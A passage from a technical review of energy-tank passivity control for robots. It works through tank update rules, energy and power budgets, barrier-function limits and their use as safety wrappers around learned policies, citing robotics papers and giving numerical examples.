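The second line substitutes the two rows of the link, the third cancels the command's power against the tank's, and the last holds because friction only removes energy. So the robot and tank together are passive at the interaction port, with $E + V_t$ as their stored energy. The command $w$ no longer appears in the third line, so the proof is the same whether $w$ comes from a neural network or a random number generator.

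The proof needs a tank that isn't empty, partly because the link divides by $x_t$. Software can avoid the division by storing $V_t$ directly and subtracting the work, but passivity also requires a storage function that never goes negative. If the tank's energy could fall without limit, the same four-line proof would wrongly imply that the motor with force $cv$ is passive.

### What happens when the tank runs out

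The software therefore sends $\alpha w$ to the motors instead of $w$. Califano and colleagues give the rule

$$\alpha = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V_t \ge \varepsilon, \text{ or if } V_t < \varepsilon \text{ and } \dot V_t > 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } V_t < \varepsilon \text{ and } \dot V_t \le 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive energy and $\dot V_t$ is the rate that the full command would produce. With an empty tank, a command that brakes the robot still gets through, and it puts energy back. Zanella and colleagues use a blunter rule that sets all the torques to zero once the tank is down to $\varepsilon$.

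At zero torque, a moving arm coasts until friction or an obstacle stops it, and an arm that was holding itself up falls. Designers can prevent the fall by keeping gravity compensation outside the tank, since torques that cancel the arm's weight are passive. Risiglione, Sleiman and colleagues do this for an arm on a four-legged robot in *Passivity-based control for haptic teleoperation of a legged manipulator* (2021).

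Califano and colleagues work through the simplest case, a 1 kg mass that starts at rest with 1 J in the tank, while the controller pushes it with a steady 1 N. After $t$ seconds the speed is $t$ m/s and the push has done $t^2/2$ joules of work, so

$$V_t = 1 - \tfrac12t^2.$$

The tank is empty at $t = \sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ s, when the mass has travelled 1 m. Apart from the small reserve $\varepsilon$, the joule is now kinetic energy, and the mass coasts at about 1.41 m/s.

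### Why an exponential tank empties too

In this example the quadratic tank has the state $x_t = \sqrt{2-t^2}$. In general, the link divides by the slope of the energy function. For the quadratic tank that slope is $x_t$, so the link divides by zero when the state reaches zero at 1.41 s. Zheng, Yuan and Huang proposed a different energy function in 2018, $V_t = e^{x_t}$. Its slope is positive for every finite $x_t$, so it seems that the division can never fail, which would make the cut-off unnecessary.

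Califano and colleagues use the same mass to show that this is wrong. Starting from $x_t = 0$, which again means 1 J, the state follows

$$\dot x_t = -\frac{t}{e^{x_t}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_t = \ln\!\left(1 - \tfrac12t^2\right).$$

The state is −3.9 at 1.4 s and −8.1 at 1.414 s. It diverges to minus infinity at $\sqrt2$ s, after which the equation has no solution. In both versions the energy falls as $1 - t^2/2$, because $\dot V_t = -w^\top\dot q$ whatever function the designer picks. The exponential only relabels the empty tank as $x_t = -\infty$. The tank still empties at the same time, so both versions need the cut-off. Califano and colleagues call the exponential's supposed advantage a "coordinate-based illusion".

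### The sampled tank

A digital controller sets a torque $w_k$, holds it for a period $T$ and then sets the next. Writing $e_k$ for the tank's energy at step $k$, the update is

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - w_k^\top(q_{k+1} - q_k).$$

The subtracted term is torque times change in joint position, because $w_k$ is constant during the step and comes out of the work integral $\int w_k^\top\dot q\,dt$. The result is exact for any $T$, provided that the motor holds the torque constant during the step and the position sensor is at the motor. The same calculation corrected the passivity observer for a held force. *Bridging the gap between passivity and transparency* (Franken, Stramigioli and colleagues, 2010) had already used it for tanks in teleoperation.

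The exact update matters more when steps are long. If the controller of the 1 kg mass runs at only 10 steps a second, the update correctly subtracts 0.98 J from the tank over the first 1.4 s. Multiplying the force by the speed at the start of each step would subtract only 0.91 J. If a policy sends targets to a faster inner controller, the torque changes between the policy's outputs, so the software has to update the tank at the inner controller's rate.

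Zanella and colleagues then remove refilling. Their tank subtracts

$$\Delta e_{k+1} = \max\!\left(0,\; w_k^\top(q_{k+1} - q_k)\right),$$

so it can only go down. They justify this by noting that many machines can't recover the energy that flows back into their motors. The rule makes repetitive work expensive. If the lifting torque counts towards the tank, raising 1 kg by half a metre costs 4.9 J, and a refilling tank gets that back when the arm lowers the weight again. Without refilling, the arm pays another 4.9 J on every lift.

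Their theorem is the sampled counterpart of the four-line proof. If the torques are constant within each step and the tank follows the no-refill rule, then at every step

$$(E_{k+1} + e_{k+1}) - (E_k + e_k) \le \int_{kT}^{(k+1)T} F^\top\dot x\,ds.$$

To prove it, write $a = w_k^\top(q_{k+1} - q_k)$ for the motors' work during the step and $R \ge 0$ for the energy lost to friction. Integrating the arm's power balance over the step gives

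$$E_{k+1} - E_k = a - R + \int_{kT}^{(k+1)T} F^\top\dot x\,ds.$$

The tank changes by $-\max(0, a)$. Adding the two changes replaces $a$ with $a - \max(0,a) = \min(0,a)$. Neither $\min(0,a)$ nor $-R$ can be positive, so dropping both gives the inequality. When the motors brake, $a$ is negative and the tank does not gain that energy, so the energy adds to the passivity margin.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that $e_k$ stays above zero, because the software checks the tank before a step, but the energy the step uses is known only afterwards. A joint turning at 2 rad/s under a torque of 20 N·m uses 0.8 J in a 20 ms step, even if the tank held only 0.1 J. Under the rules of Zanella and colleagues, the next step gets zero torque, so the motors can use at most one step's work more than the initial energy. This bound is finite, but the last step's work may not be negligible with slow policies and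 strong motors.

Franken and colleagues prevent a step from using more energy than the tank holds by limiting the torque $\tau$ so that $T\tau v_{\max} \le e_k$, where $v_{\max}$ is the highest speed the mechanism might reach. With 0.05 J left and a top speed of 2 rad/s, this allows 25 N·m for a 1 ms step but only 1.25 N·m for a 20 ms step. The threshold $\varepsilon$ can instead be set to the most energy that one step could use, as Risiglione and colleagues point out.

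On the legged robot itself, Risiglione and colleagues predict the tank's next energy level from the current joint velocities, and their whole-body controller searches for torques that keep it above the minimum. They give this constraint a lower priority than moving in the intended direction because they consider strict passivity too conservative. This is reasonable for performance, but it means the tank no longer guarantees passivity.

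### From rerouted energy to two layers

Energy tanks grew out of work on moving energy around inside a controller. In *Port-Based Asymptotic Curve Tracking for Mechanical Systems*, Duindam and Stramigioli (2004) studied how to keep a robot on a curve when its timing along the curve didn't matter. A virtual valley along the curve pulls the robot back, but only after centrifugal and Coriolis forces have pushed it off. They added terms that divert kinetic energy from unwanted directions into the direction of the curve without changing the total. In simulation, a two-link arm converged to a circle.

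Califano and colleagues date the energy tank to 2006. This fits the papers better than the account in *Passivity-based variable impedance control for redundant manipulators* (Michel, Ott and Lee, 2020), which credits Duindam and Stramigioli's paper with the first tank. Duindam and Stramigioli's controller doesn't store energy for later use. They only suggest adding a store, and point to an earlier controller by Li and Horowitz that kept energy in a virtual flywheel.

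The 2006 paper, *Position drift compensation in port-Hamiltonian based telemanipulation*, by Secchi, Stramigioli and Fantuzzi, addresses position drift between an operator's handle and a remote robot. Here the drift is a side effect of encoding force and velocity as waves to keep a delayed link passive. Removing the offset takes energy, which a passive controller can't create. Secchi, Stramigioli and Fantuzzi therefore saved part of the energy that the controller's virtual dampers were already removing and used it to change the rest length of a virtual spring.

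*Compensation of position errors in passivity based teleoperation* (2008), a follow-up by the same three engineers, presents a method that saves all of that energy and also recovers the energy lost with dropped data packets. Each packet carries a running total of the energy sent so far, so the receiver can calculate how much was lost.

So the original tank lived on recycled energy. If $d = \dot q^\top D\dot q$ is the power lost to damping and the software credits a fraction $\sigma$ of it to the tank, the balance becomes

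$$\dot E + \dot V_t = F^\top\dot x - (1-\sigma)\,d.$$

The system remains passive with recycling for any $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, but recycling reduces the passivity margin, leaving none at $\sigma = 1$. The software also has to know $d$. It can calculate the losses of a virtual damper exactly, but it has to estimate those from real joint friction. If the estimate is too high, the tank receives energy that never existed and the proof fails.

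In earlier teleoperation designs, the same signals carried both the energy and the feel of the remote object, so measures that kept the link passive also degraded the feel. Franken and colleagues split the controller into two layers to avoid this. The upper layer computes the torques that would give the best feel. The lower layer, which has an energy tank at each end of the link, reduces those torques when there isn't enough energy for them.

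The tanks exchange energy in packets. The sender deducts an amount before transmitting it, and the receiver adds it on arrival, so delays and lost packets can't create energy, though a lost packet destroys the energy it carried. The exchange also ties up energy in the link. If each end sends 1% of a 1 J tank every millisecond over a link with a delay of 100 ms, another joule is in transit in each direction.

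The operator supplies the energy through a light damper, which acts on the handle whenever the local tank is below its target level. Franken and colleagues stress that the damper collects energy for the remote robot to use, whereas a passivity controller dissipates surplus energy that the software created. The journal version, *Bilateral Telemanipulation with Time Delays* (Franken, Stramigioli and colleagues, 2011), concludes that any bilateral controller can run passively this way, with no assumption about the delay. A tank around a learned policy has the same structure, with the network as the upper layer.

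### Variable stiffness

*A Tank-Based Approach to Impedance Control with Variable Stiffness* (Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi, 2013) used a tank to cover the energy that a robot adds when it stiffens a virtual spring. Its example was pushing a needle through layers of tissue that differ in stiffness. *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery* (Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues, 2015) extended this to admittance control, in which the virtual mass and damping can vary too.

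They split the stiffness into a constant part $K_c$ and a variable part $K_v(t)$. The constant spring is passive, so the tank only has to supply energy for the variable part's force $-K_v\tilde x$, where $\tilde x$ is the distance from the setpoint. In the earlier example of a spring stiffened from 200 to 1,000 N/m, the tank loses the added joule gradually, as the extra 800 N/m pulls the hand back. If the tank runs out before the hand reaches the setpoint, the variable force drops to zero and the robot continues with the constant spring.

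Falling back on the controller's passive part is a gentler failure than commanding zero torque. A policy that sets the stiffness of an impedance controller can fail this way, but a policy that outputs raw torques can't, because it has no passive part.

In admittance control, the proof also assumes that the robot follows the simulated motion perfectly. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), which puts a tank on a robot guide dog, notes that when tracking errors are not negligible, the proof applies only to the simulated mass-spring-damper system. The same caution applies to policies that output velocities if the tank's energy is calculated from simulated rather than measured motion.

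*Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (2026) tested the 2013 controller on a stiffness profile made of repeated pulses. After about 15 s the tank had too little energy left, and the controller fell back to a lower stiffness. The tank didn't recover enough energy between pulses for the controller to follow the profile again. The paper's own method followed the whole profile without a tank by continuously adjusting the virtual inertia to compensate for the injected energy. But this method needs a controller with an adjustable virtual inertia, so it can't replace a tank around an arbitrary network.

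### Caps, leaks and valves

A tank that refills can accumulate a lot of energy over a long task. Ferraguti and colleagues warn that this stored energy could let the robot behave unstably in practice while remaining formally passive. The surplus that a passivity observer builds up during earlier contact creates the same problem. The usual remedy is to cap the tank's energy and discard any excess.

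Even a low cap can leave enough energy for a noticeable jolt. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* used a cap of 1 J for a robot with an effective mass of about 5 kg at the hand, enough to accelerate that mass to just over 0.6 m/s. The commanded force still jumped and jittered, because the tank could hold energy while the robot stood still and release it within one time step. In one test the tank controller exceeded the passivity limit by 0.036 J, compared with 0.002 J for the paper's own method, which relies on the energy in the virtual spring. This small violation shows that an implementation can break a limit guaranteed by the continuous-time proof.

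A leak can remove energy that would otherwise stay in the tank while the robot is at rest. *A Passivity-based Approach for Variable Stiffness Control with Dynamical Systems* (2023) uses the stored energy as the tank's state and adds a term that drains it towards zero when the robot stops. The leak can't break passivity because it only reduces the stored energy, but a robot that pauses may then have no energy left to continue.

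Valves control how energy leaves the tank. Michel and colleagues use a single tank for an arm that has more joints than its main task needs and can use the spare ones for a second task. Each use of energy that could break passivity has its own valve, a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the tank level. Sharing the tank lets energy dissipated in one task support the other. Separate tanks would be more conservative, but would prevent one task from using up the other's energy. Valves can also respond to power rather than the energy level. *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (2022) uses such valves to limit how fast a flying robot's controller drains the tank.

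The abrupt cut-off causes trouble of its own. If a refilling tank hovers around $\varepsilon$, the command can switch on and off every few cycles. Risiglione and colleagues smooth the transition at the operator's handle. Below a threshold $\zeta$ they multiply the force by $e_k/\zeta$, so half the threshold energy gives half the force, and they add damping that draws energy from the operator as the tank runs low. Leaving out the damping and the exchange with the other tank, the sampled update becomes

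$$e_{k+1} = e_k\left(1 - \frac{w_k^\top(q_{k+1}-q_k)}{\zeta}\right),$$

where $w_k$ is the force before scaling. The energy stays positive as long as $w_k^\top(q_{k+1}-q_k)$ is less than $\zeta$ in every step. So a large enough $\zeta$ also prevents the overdraft, though the commands start to weaken earlier.

### How a tank differs from an observer

An observer at the control port and a refilling tank do the same sum. If $W_n$ is the net work that the commands have done on the robot by step $n$, the observer's total is $E(n) = -W_n$ and the tank holds

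$$e_n = e_0 - W_n = e_0 + E(n).$$

A passivity observer is equivalent to an energy tank that starts empty and has no cap, until either one intervenes. Moving the observer's trigger from zero to $-e_0$ gives it the same allowance as a tank that starts with energy $e_0$. Hannaford and Ryu likewise set their trigger below zero to account for friction. The total for a no-refill tank is different because it leaves out all the work the robot does on its motors.

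They differ more in what they do at the limit. A tank withholds the command, whereas an observer lets the command through and adds damping to remove the energy that has already escaped. Take the 1 kg mass and the 1 N push again, now with an observer that starts at zero, uses the exact work formula and runs every millisecond. Any motion puts the sum below zero. At speed $v$ the deficit is $\tfrac12mv^2$, so the damper resists with $mv/(2T)$, which balances the push when

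$$v = \frac{2TF}{m} = 2\text{ mm/s}.$$

The mass creeps along at that speed, whereas the tank let it reach 1.41 m/s and then left it coasting.

Simply withholding a command needs no velocity measurement, so it avoids the damper's jolts and chatter at low speed. It also never sends a larger torque than the policy requested. However, it can't slow a robot that is already moving too fast.

The advance allowance delays intervention. With the virtual wall from the previous section, which creates a surplus of 5 mJ per contact, an observer that starts at zero acts during the first release, while a refilling tank that starts with 1 J acts only after about 200 contacts. A no-refill tank with the same 1 J would run out during the eighth contact, because each contact drains the full 127.5 mJ that the wall returns. But a perfect virtual spring, which creates no energy, would also empty it at the end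 of the eighth contact. A no-refill tank therefore limits how much work the motors do, and its running out is not evidence that the controller has created energy.

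## Energy budgets, power limits and minimal corrections

The passivity proof for an energy tank holds for any finite starting energy, so it can't be used to choose one. Califano and colleagues note that the starting energy is the only parameter the designer has to set in the basic tank. Suppose a robot's hand has an effective mass of 4 kg, meaning that it responds to a push like a free 4 kg object. If all the tank's energy becomes motion, the hand can reach 0.5 m/s with a starting energy of 0.5 J and 5 m/s with 50 J, and the robot is formally passive in both cases.

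A large budget leaves the policy practically unchecked, because every command reaches the motors unchanged until the tank is empty. Zanella and colleagues write that with a budget this large, the tank "reduces to a trick to formally prove passivity".

Roboticists call the result "practically unstable" behaviour, meaning that the robot's motion grows or oscillates as in an unstable system even though its total energy is bounded. *A Null-space based Approach for a Safe and Effective Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives this as the risk of storing too much energy in a tank. For example, if the motor pushes the 4 kg hand in its direction of motion with force $cv$, where $c = 8$ N·s/m, and the hand starts at 0.05 m/s, its speed grows as $e^{2t}$. With 0.5 J in the tank, the growth stops after about 1.2 s, at 0.5 m/s. With 50 J, it continues for 2.3 s and reaches 5 m/s. The tank bounds the speed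 in both cases, but 5 m/s may be well beyond what the robot or anyone near it can withstand.

### Task energy

One way to choose the budget is to measure what the task needs. The task energy $e^*$ is the smallest starting budget with which a given policy completes a given task without emptying the tank. Zanella and colleagues credit the idea to a 2015 paper by Schindlbeck and Haddadin. Leaving out the small reserve $\varepsilon$, a run of $N$ steps needs

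$$e^* = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\max\!\left(0,\; w_k^\top(q_{k+1}-q_k)\right)$$

with a no-refill tank, and

$$e^* = \max_{n\le N}\;\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k^\top(q_{k+1}-q_k)$$

with a refilling one. The first is all the work the motors do, and the second is the highest net total reached along the way. The two can be far apart. Lifting and lowering the earlier 1 kg weight ten times takes 49 J without refilling and 4.9 J with it.

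Zanella and colleagues estimate $e^*$ by running the policy many times (100 in a simulated door-opening task) with no disturbance and the cut-off disabled. They record the energy each run uses and start the tank slightly above the maximum. With this budget, unlike an arbitrary one, an empty tank suggests that something has gone wrong, because the robot has used more energy than in any of the recorded runs.

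Suppose the energy budget is set to the most energy used in any of 100 normal test runs. If runs are independent and conditions don't change, the next normal run has a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding the budget and being interrupted. More test runs would make these false alarms rarer. Adding a margin above that maximum would too, but it would also let the robot release more energy before it stops.

Zanella and colleagues tested the warning by applying an outside force to the simulated robot, strong enough to empty the tank. The test shows that the tank stops further energy use, but not how small a disturbance it can detect. The tank also can't detect failures that use little energy, such as when a robot freezes or drops its load, because it may still have energy left at the end. An empty tank doesn't always mean danger either, since a stiff hinge could also drain it.

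### Tasks with uneven energy needs

The method works less well when normal runs differ a lot. Suppose a policy lifts boxes of between 0.5 and 10 kg onto a shelf 1 m up, and the work of lifting them counts towards the tank. The lightest box needs 4.9 J and the heaviest 98 J, so the budget has to be about 100 J. When the robot lifts the lightest box, about 95 J is left over, enough to accelerate the hand and box to about 6.5 m/s, so an empty tank is a very late sign that something has gone wrong. Lowering the budget to 50 J would still leave a lot of spare energy for light boxes, and would stop the robot from lifting any box heavier than about 5 kg onto the shelf.

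Weighing the box first would allow a tight budget for every box, $mgh$ plus a joule or two, but software outside the policy would then have to recognize the task and measure the weight. If that software relies on the policy's own estimate of the weight, an error in the estimate also changes the limit meant to contain the policy.

Long tasks have a similar problem. Wiping a table against 10 N of friction at 0.1 m/s takes 1 W, or 3,600 J an hour. A budget for the whole hour hardly constrains the first minute. No finite budget is enough for walking that continues indefinitely.

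### Limits on power

Even a budget that fits the task does not control how fast the energy comes out. A task might use 5 J over 10 s, an average of 0.5 W. One bad command could release the same 5 J in 50 ms, an average of 100 W, and accelerate the 4 kg hand to 1.6 m/s. *Valve-based Virtual Energy Tanks* (Shahriari, Johannsmeier and Haddadin, 2018) added valves to the tank to address power as well as passivity. The valves also distribute energy among several controllers in order of task priority.

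A simple power valve multiplies the command $w$ by

$$\alpha_P = \begin{cases} P_{\max}/P & \text{if } P > P_{\max}, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad P = w^\top\dot q.$$

Commands that brake the robot have negative $P$ and pass unchanged. The valve can't break passivity because it only reduces the energy that the motors inject. But it doesn't cap speed, since kinetic energy can build up at the permitted rate. With a limit of 2 W, the 4 kg hand can reach 0.32 m/s after 0.1 s and 1 m/s after 1 s. The power limit gives a person or another safety system time to react, while the budget determines the speed at which acceleration stops. A robot pressing against something that doesn't move delivers no power, so neither limit restricts how hard it presses.

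A fixed limit also works poorly when a task's power needs vary. Lifting a 10 kg box at 0.2 m/s takes about 20 W, enough to accelerate an empty 4 kg hand to 1 m/s in a tenth of a second. *Power Flow Regulation, Adaptation, and Learning for Intrinsically Robust Virtual Energy Tanks* (2019) replaces the fixed limit with a power reference that can permit a lot of power at one stage of the task and little at the next. The system learns the reference's parameters conservatively. Performance improved in tests with a Franka Emika Panda arm on a force-based task. Zanella and colleagues object that such methods specify the task very rigidly and scale badly to complex tasks. A policy that chooses its own order of steps, or retries a failed grasp, would not fit a fixed power schedule.

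Power can also serve as a warning signal. Califano and colleagues mention a flying robot whose controller treats a spike in the power drawn from the tank as a sign that the robot may have lost contact with the surface it was pushing on.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function can replace the basic tank's abrupt cut-off with a more gradual limit. It is a quantity $h$ that must not become negative, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin. The controller restricts how fast $h$ may fall:

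$$\dot h \ge -\eta h,$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If $h$ starts positive, it stays positive.

For a tank, $h$ is the energy above the floor, $V_t - \varepsilon$. Since the tank loses energy at the rate $w^\top\dot q$, the condition becomes

$$w^\top\dot q \le \eta\,(V_t - \varepsilon).$$

This is a power limit that shrinks as the tank empties. In the earlier example, a steady 1 N push acts on a 1 kg mass and the tank starts with 1 J. With the floor at zero and $\eta = 2$ per second, the push stays below the limit for the first second. At 1 s the mass is moving at 1 m/s, the tank holds 0.5 J, and the push uses exactly the permitted 1 W. From then on the software weakens the push. At 1.41 s, when the basic tank would cut the push from 1 N to zero, it is still about 0.35 N.

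The mass still approaches the same final speed of 1.41 m/s, because the barrier eventually lets the whole joule through. A smoother limit therefore avoids an abrupt change in the command but does not correct a budget that is too large. With 50 J in the tank and the same $\eta$, the initial power limit would be 100 W. In a sampled controller, the tank's energy can also fall below the floor by the energy of one step, as in the basic tank, unless the software accounts for the motion during that step.

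*Passivity-Based Decentralized Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Delays Using Control Barrier Functions* (2019) criticizes earlier tank methods for adding artificial damping to keep the tank from going negative, without looking for the best way to prevent this. The paper instead treats passivity as a barrier condition and uses optimization to find a command that satisfies it.

### The closest passive command

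The optimization is easiest to see with motor torques. Let $P_a \ge 0$ be the power the tank currently allows. The software looks for the torques $\tau$ closest to the policy's request $w$:

$$\min_\tau \|\tau - w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tau^\top\dot q \le P_a.$$

If $w$ satisfies the limit, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the permitted torques lie on one side of a plane perpendicular to $\dot q$, and the shortest way back to that plane is along $\dot q$. This gives

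$$\tau = w - \frac{w^\top\dot q - P_a}{\dot q^\top\dot q}\,\dot q.$$

The correction is proportional to the velocity and opposes it, so the closest passive command is the policy's own command plus a damper. Because the correction only removes excess power from the current command, its size is at most $\|w\|$, whereas the passivity controller's force can become very large at low speed.

Benzi and Secchi (2021), in *An Optimization Approach for a Robust and Flexible Control in Collaborative Applications*, solve a similar problem for a robot that takes velocity commands. A simulated mass and damper, the admittance controller, proposes a velocity $v_d$. The software then finds the closest velocity $v$ for which the energy exchanged with the contact force $F$ keeps the tank above its floor. Over one period $T$, the condition is

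$$e_k + F^\top v\,T \ge \varepsilon.$$

It is linear in $v$, so a standard solver can handle it in real time.

The optimization can preserve motion that a scaling factor would block. Suppose the hand touches a frictionless surface that pushes back with 20 N, and the controller commands it to slide along the surface at 0.3 m/s while pressing in at 0.1 m/s. Pressing in draws 2 W from the tank, and sliding draws nothing. If the tank has reached its floor, a scaling factor stops both motions. The optimization removes only the inward motion, so the hand keeps sliding.

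Benzi and Secchi put other constraints into the same optimization, including joint limits and a minimum distance from obstacles. When these conflict, the software may relax them but not passivity. They tested the method on a Universal Robots UR10e arm with a 2 ms cycle. In one experiment, an operator pushed the arm towards an obstacle, and a virtual repulsive force that drew energy from the tank resisted once the arm was within 0.5 m. As the tank's energy approached its lower limit, the software replaced the requested behaviour, including the repulsive force, with a passive approximation. Keeping a robot passive can therefore weaken a protective behaviour.

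Their tank counts energy at the interaction port, where the force is zero in free space, so it doesn't constrain the robot when the robot isn't touching anything. Benzi and Secchi present this as an advantage because it leaves the robot free to do its task. But the 4 kg hand could also approach someone at 5 m/s without using any of the budget, and no arm can stop from that speed in one 2 ms cycle. As in other admittance control, the proof assumes perfect tracking, so it doesn't cover the momentum of a real arm after contact. A tank at the control port would have counted the work of accelerating the arm.

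Capelli, Secchi and Sabattini published a related method in 2022 that combines optimization with a barrier on the tank's energy. According to *A Novel Safety-Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions* (Michel, Saveriano and Lee, 2024), the method finds the power flow closest to the requested one while limiting the outflow to $\eta$ times the energy above the floor. Zanella and colleagues point out that the starting energy is still arbitrary in both this method and later work by Benzi, and that different starting energies give different passive approximations.

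The optimization also measures closeness only by the numerical difference between commands. A small change in torque can make a robot miss a button, while a large one may not matter in free space. The correction may put the robot in a state that did not occur during the policy's training, and the optimization does not account for this.

### An energy floor and a power limit together

Michel and colleagues combine an energy floor with a separate power limit. Their tank tracks its energy $s$ and the rate $\dot s$ at which that energy changes. If the command would draw power $P_d$, the software picks the value $u$ closest to $-P_d$ that satisfies two barrier conditions. The tank then follows

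$$\ddot s = k_f\,(u - \dot s),$$

and the software multiplies the command by $-u/P_d$. Their experiments used $k_f = 100$ per second. Writing $p$ for a second constant, which they set to 7 per second, the two conditions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\ddot s + p\,(\dot s + P_{\max}) &\ge 0, \\
\ddot s + 2p\,\dot s + p^2(s - \varepsilon) &\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first keeps the outflow below $P_{\max}$. The second lets the energy approach its floor no faster than a critically damped spring settles, so the energy doesn't overshoot the floor.

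Since $\dot s$ follows $u$ with a slight delay, the tank's energy isn't an exact record of the work done. Integrating the tank equation from rest gives a bound on the energy that the scaled command can inject:

$$\int P_{\text{injected}}\,dt \le s_0 - \varepsilon + \frac{P_{\max}}{k_f}.$$

The last term is the possible error from the delay. The controller is passive as long as this error is smaller than the reserve $\varepsilon$.

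The first test of the tank used a seven-joint Kuka arm that moved sideways while pressing down with 10 N. The tank started at 10 J with a floor of 9.5 J, so half a joule was available, and the power limit was 0.6 W. The possible error was 6 mJ. When the arm lost contact because of a planning error, the unprotected controller accelerated it until it hit the table. With the tank, the power limit started to reduce the 10 N force once the arm was falling at about 6 cm/s. The tank then reached its floor and the arm came smoothly to rest.

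In a second test, the controller gradually stiffened a virtual spring, with 4.5 J available and a power limit of 4.5 W. The new tank stayed within both limits, whereas the method of Capelli and colleagues stayed within only the energy limit. A third test, with the power limit set too high to matter, compared the new tank with a basic one. The basic tank's peak power was about twice as high because it cut off later and more abruptly.

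The test controller for the spring also had ordinary damping outside the tank, which kept slowing the arm after the tank had scaled down the spring force. A policy that outputs raw torques has no such passive part. Michel and colleagues assume that the user provides the starting energy, the energy floor and the power limit, and suggest deriving these from injury data or safety standards.

### Changing the budget during a task

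A supervisor, a separate program that follows the progress of the task, can add energy at each stage. *A task-based post-impact safety protocol based on energy tanks* uses such a scheme for a predefined task. The budget can then be small at every stage even if the whole task needs a lot. If the tank starts with $e_0$ and the supervisor adds $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$, the motors can inject at most

$$e_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i,$$

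apart from sampling errors. Strict passivity needs a bound fixed at the start, and this one grows with every refill. Adding 5 J a minute permits another 300 J every hour. Califano and colleagues say that this is where passivity breaks down, and that complex tasks need refill rules designed case by case. The rules also have to be independent of the policy. If a policy can trigger a refill by reporting that it has finished a stage, it effectively controls its own limit.

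Reinforcement learning can choose the size of the tank. Zanella and colleagues argue that it makes sense to optimize both the policy and its task energy in simulation, because each depends on the other. If the learning algorithm fixes the size before the task starts, the passivity proof still holds, as it does for any finite size. If the algorithm adds energy during the task, it acts as a supervisor, and the bound grows accordingly. The reward also has to penalize a large budget. For a fixed policy, extra energy rarely makes a task harder to complete, so rewarding only success does little to favor a small tank.

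### Separate budgets for separate purposes

A single tank lets one activity use up energy that another needs. *Haptic Probing for Subsurface-Aware Force Distribution on Layered Soft Tissue* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in a two-armed robot that presses and kneads people's shoulders. Before pressing harder, the robot gently vibrates a fingertip to find out whether bone or muscle lies beneath. Over bone, it uses a lower pressure limit and often has to add fingers to spread the load.

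The software has three energy budgets. The first covers ordinary pressing, adding fingers, and switching from the bone settings to the muscle settings. The second covers only probing. The third is reserved for the protective switch from muscle to bone, including adding any fingers the switch requires. With a shared budget, a series of ordinary switches could leave too little energy for the next probe or the protective switch. None of the budgets refills. Shi and colleagues reject recycling energy from virtual dampers because a designer could then increase the budget by choosing a higher damping gain.

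Before each switch, the software calculates how much energy it would add. For one finger with virtual mass $M$, stiffness $K$ and distance $e$ from its setpoint, changing to $M'$ and $K'$ and moving the setpoint so that the distance becomes $e + \delta$ adds

$$\Delta V = \tfrac12(M' - M)\,\dot x^2 + \tfrac12\left[K'(e+\delta)^2 - Ke^2\right].$$

For a stationary finger 1 cm from its setpoint, raising the stiffness from 500 to 1,500 N/m adds 0.05 J. If the setpoint also moves another centimetre away, the switch adds 0.275 J. A budget of 1 J would cover twenty switches of the first kind but only three of the second.

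The software blocks any switch that would exceed its budget. If it blocks a switch out of the bone settings, the robot stays in its more cautious mode. If it blocks the addition of a finger, it lowers the target force so that the pressure limit still holds. In both cases the robot does its job less well but doesn't press harder. This is better than cutting all torque, but it requires knowing which of two settings is safer, and a general-purpose policy's commands don't include that information.

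This scheme limits the energy delivered through the contact to a fixed bound, the initial stored energy plus the three budgets. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a finite budget permits that much injection and doesn't guarantee that the amount will be small. They tested the robot on three people. At high force, the measured pressure exceeded the limit for bone in 45% of samples, compared with 68% for each of two simpler controllers. On the hand whose pressure sensors did not saturate, it exceeded the limit in 6% of samples, compared with 70% and 52% for the simpler controllers. So a proof about commanded forces did not fully carry over to measured pressure. The full method also differed from the simplest controller in its probing and its use of fingers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budgets.

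### Semi-passive control

Passive control can make a robot sluggish or stop it before it finishes. Dang, Honji and Wada (2026), in *Robust Semi-passive Velocity Field Control with Boundedness Guarantees for Safe Interaction*, deliberately give up passivity when the robot's energy is low. Their controller exchanges energy between the robot and a virtual flywheel, which serves as its store. If $k$ is the kinetic energy of the two together and $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ the torque from outside, then

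$$\dot k = \dot q^\top\tau_{\text{ext}} - s(k)\,d,$$

where $d$ is never negative and depends on the speeds of the robot and the flywheel. The function $s(k)$ is zero in a chosen middle range. Above that range it is positive, and the controller removes energy. Below it $s(k)$ is negative, and the controller adds energy. The system is passive as long as $k$ stays above the lower threshold. For outside forces of bounded size and suitably chosen gains, Dang and colleagues prove that $k$ returns to the range within a finite time.

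This limits how much energy the system holds at any moment, but not how much it releases over time. A robot wiping a table against friction can draw a watt from the controller for the whole task, whereas a tank without refills would eventually run out and stop it. Unlimited release is a risk when the energy goes into something else, such as a person trying to hold the robot back. Dang and colleagues therefore also bound the power flow between the robot and its surroundings.

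The controller is harder to use as a wrapper than a tank is. It calculates its torques from a model of the robot's inertia and Coriolis forces, and needs a desired trajectory to follow. A policy could provide that trajectory, but the controller would replace any torques output by the policy. Dang and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

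## What a wrapper guarantees about a policy it cannot inspect

Folkertsma and Stramigioli write that a controller with an energy tank and a finite budget is passive "regardless of the control algorithms". Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, make the same claim for a learned policy that pushes boxes and slides a tool through a maze. The policy indeed appears nowhere in the proof. But the proof relies on five assumptions about the machine around it:

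1. The policy can put energy into the machine only through ports that the software meters.
2. The meter uses the forces and motions that actually occur at those ports.
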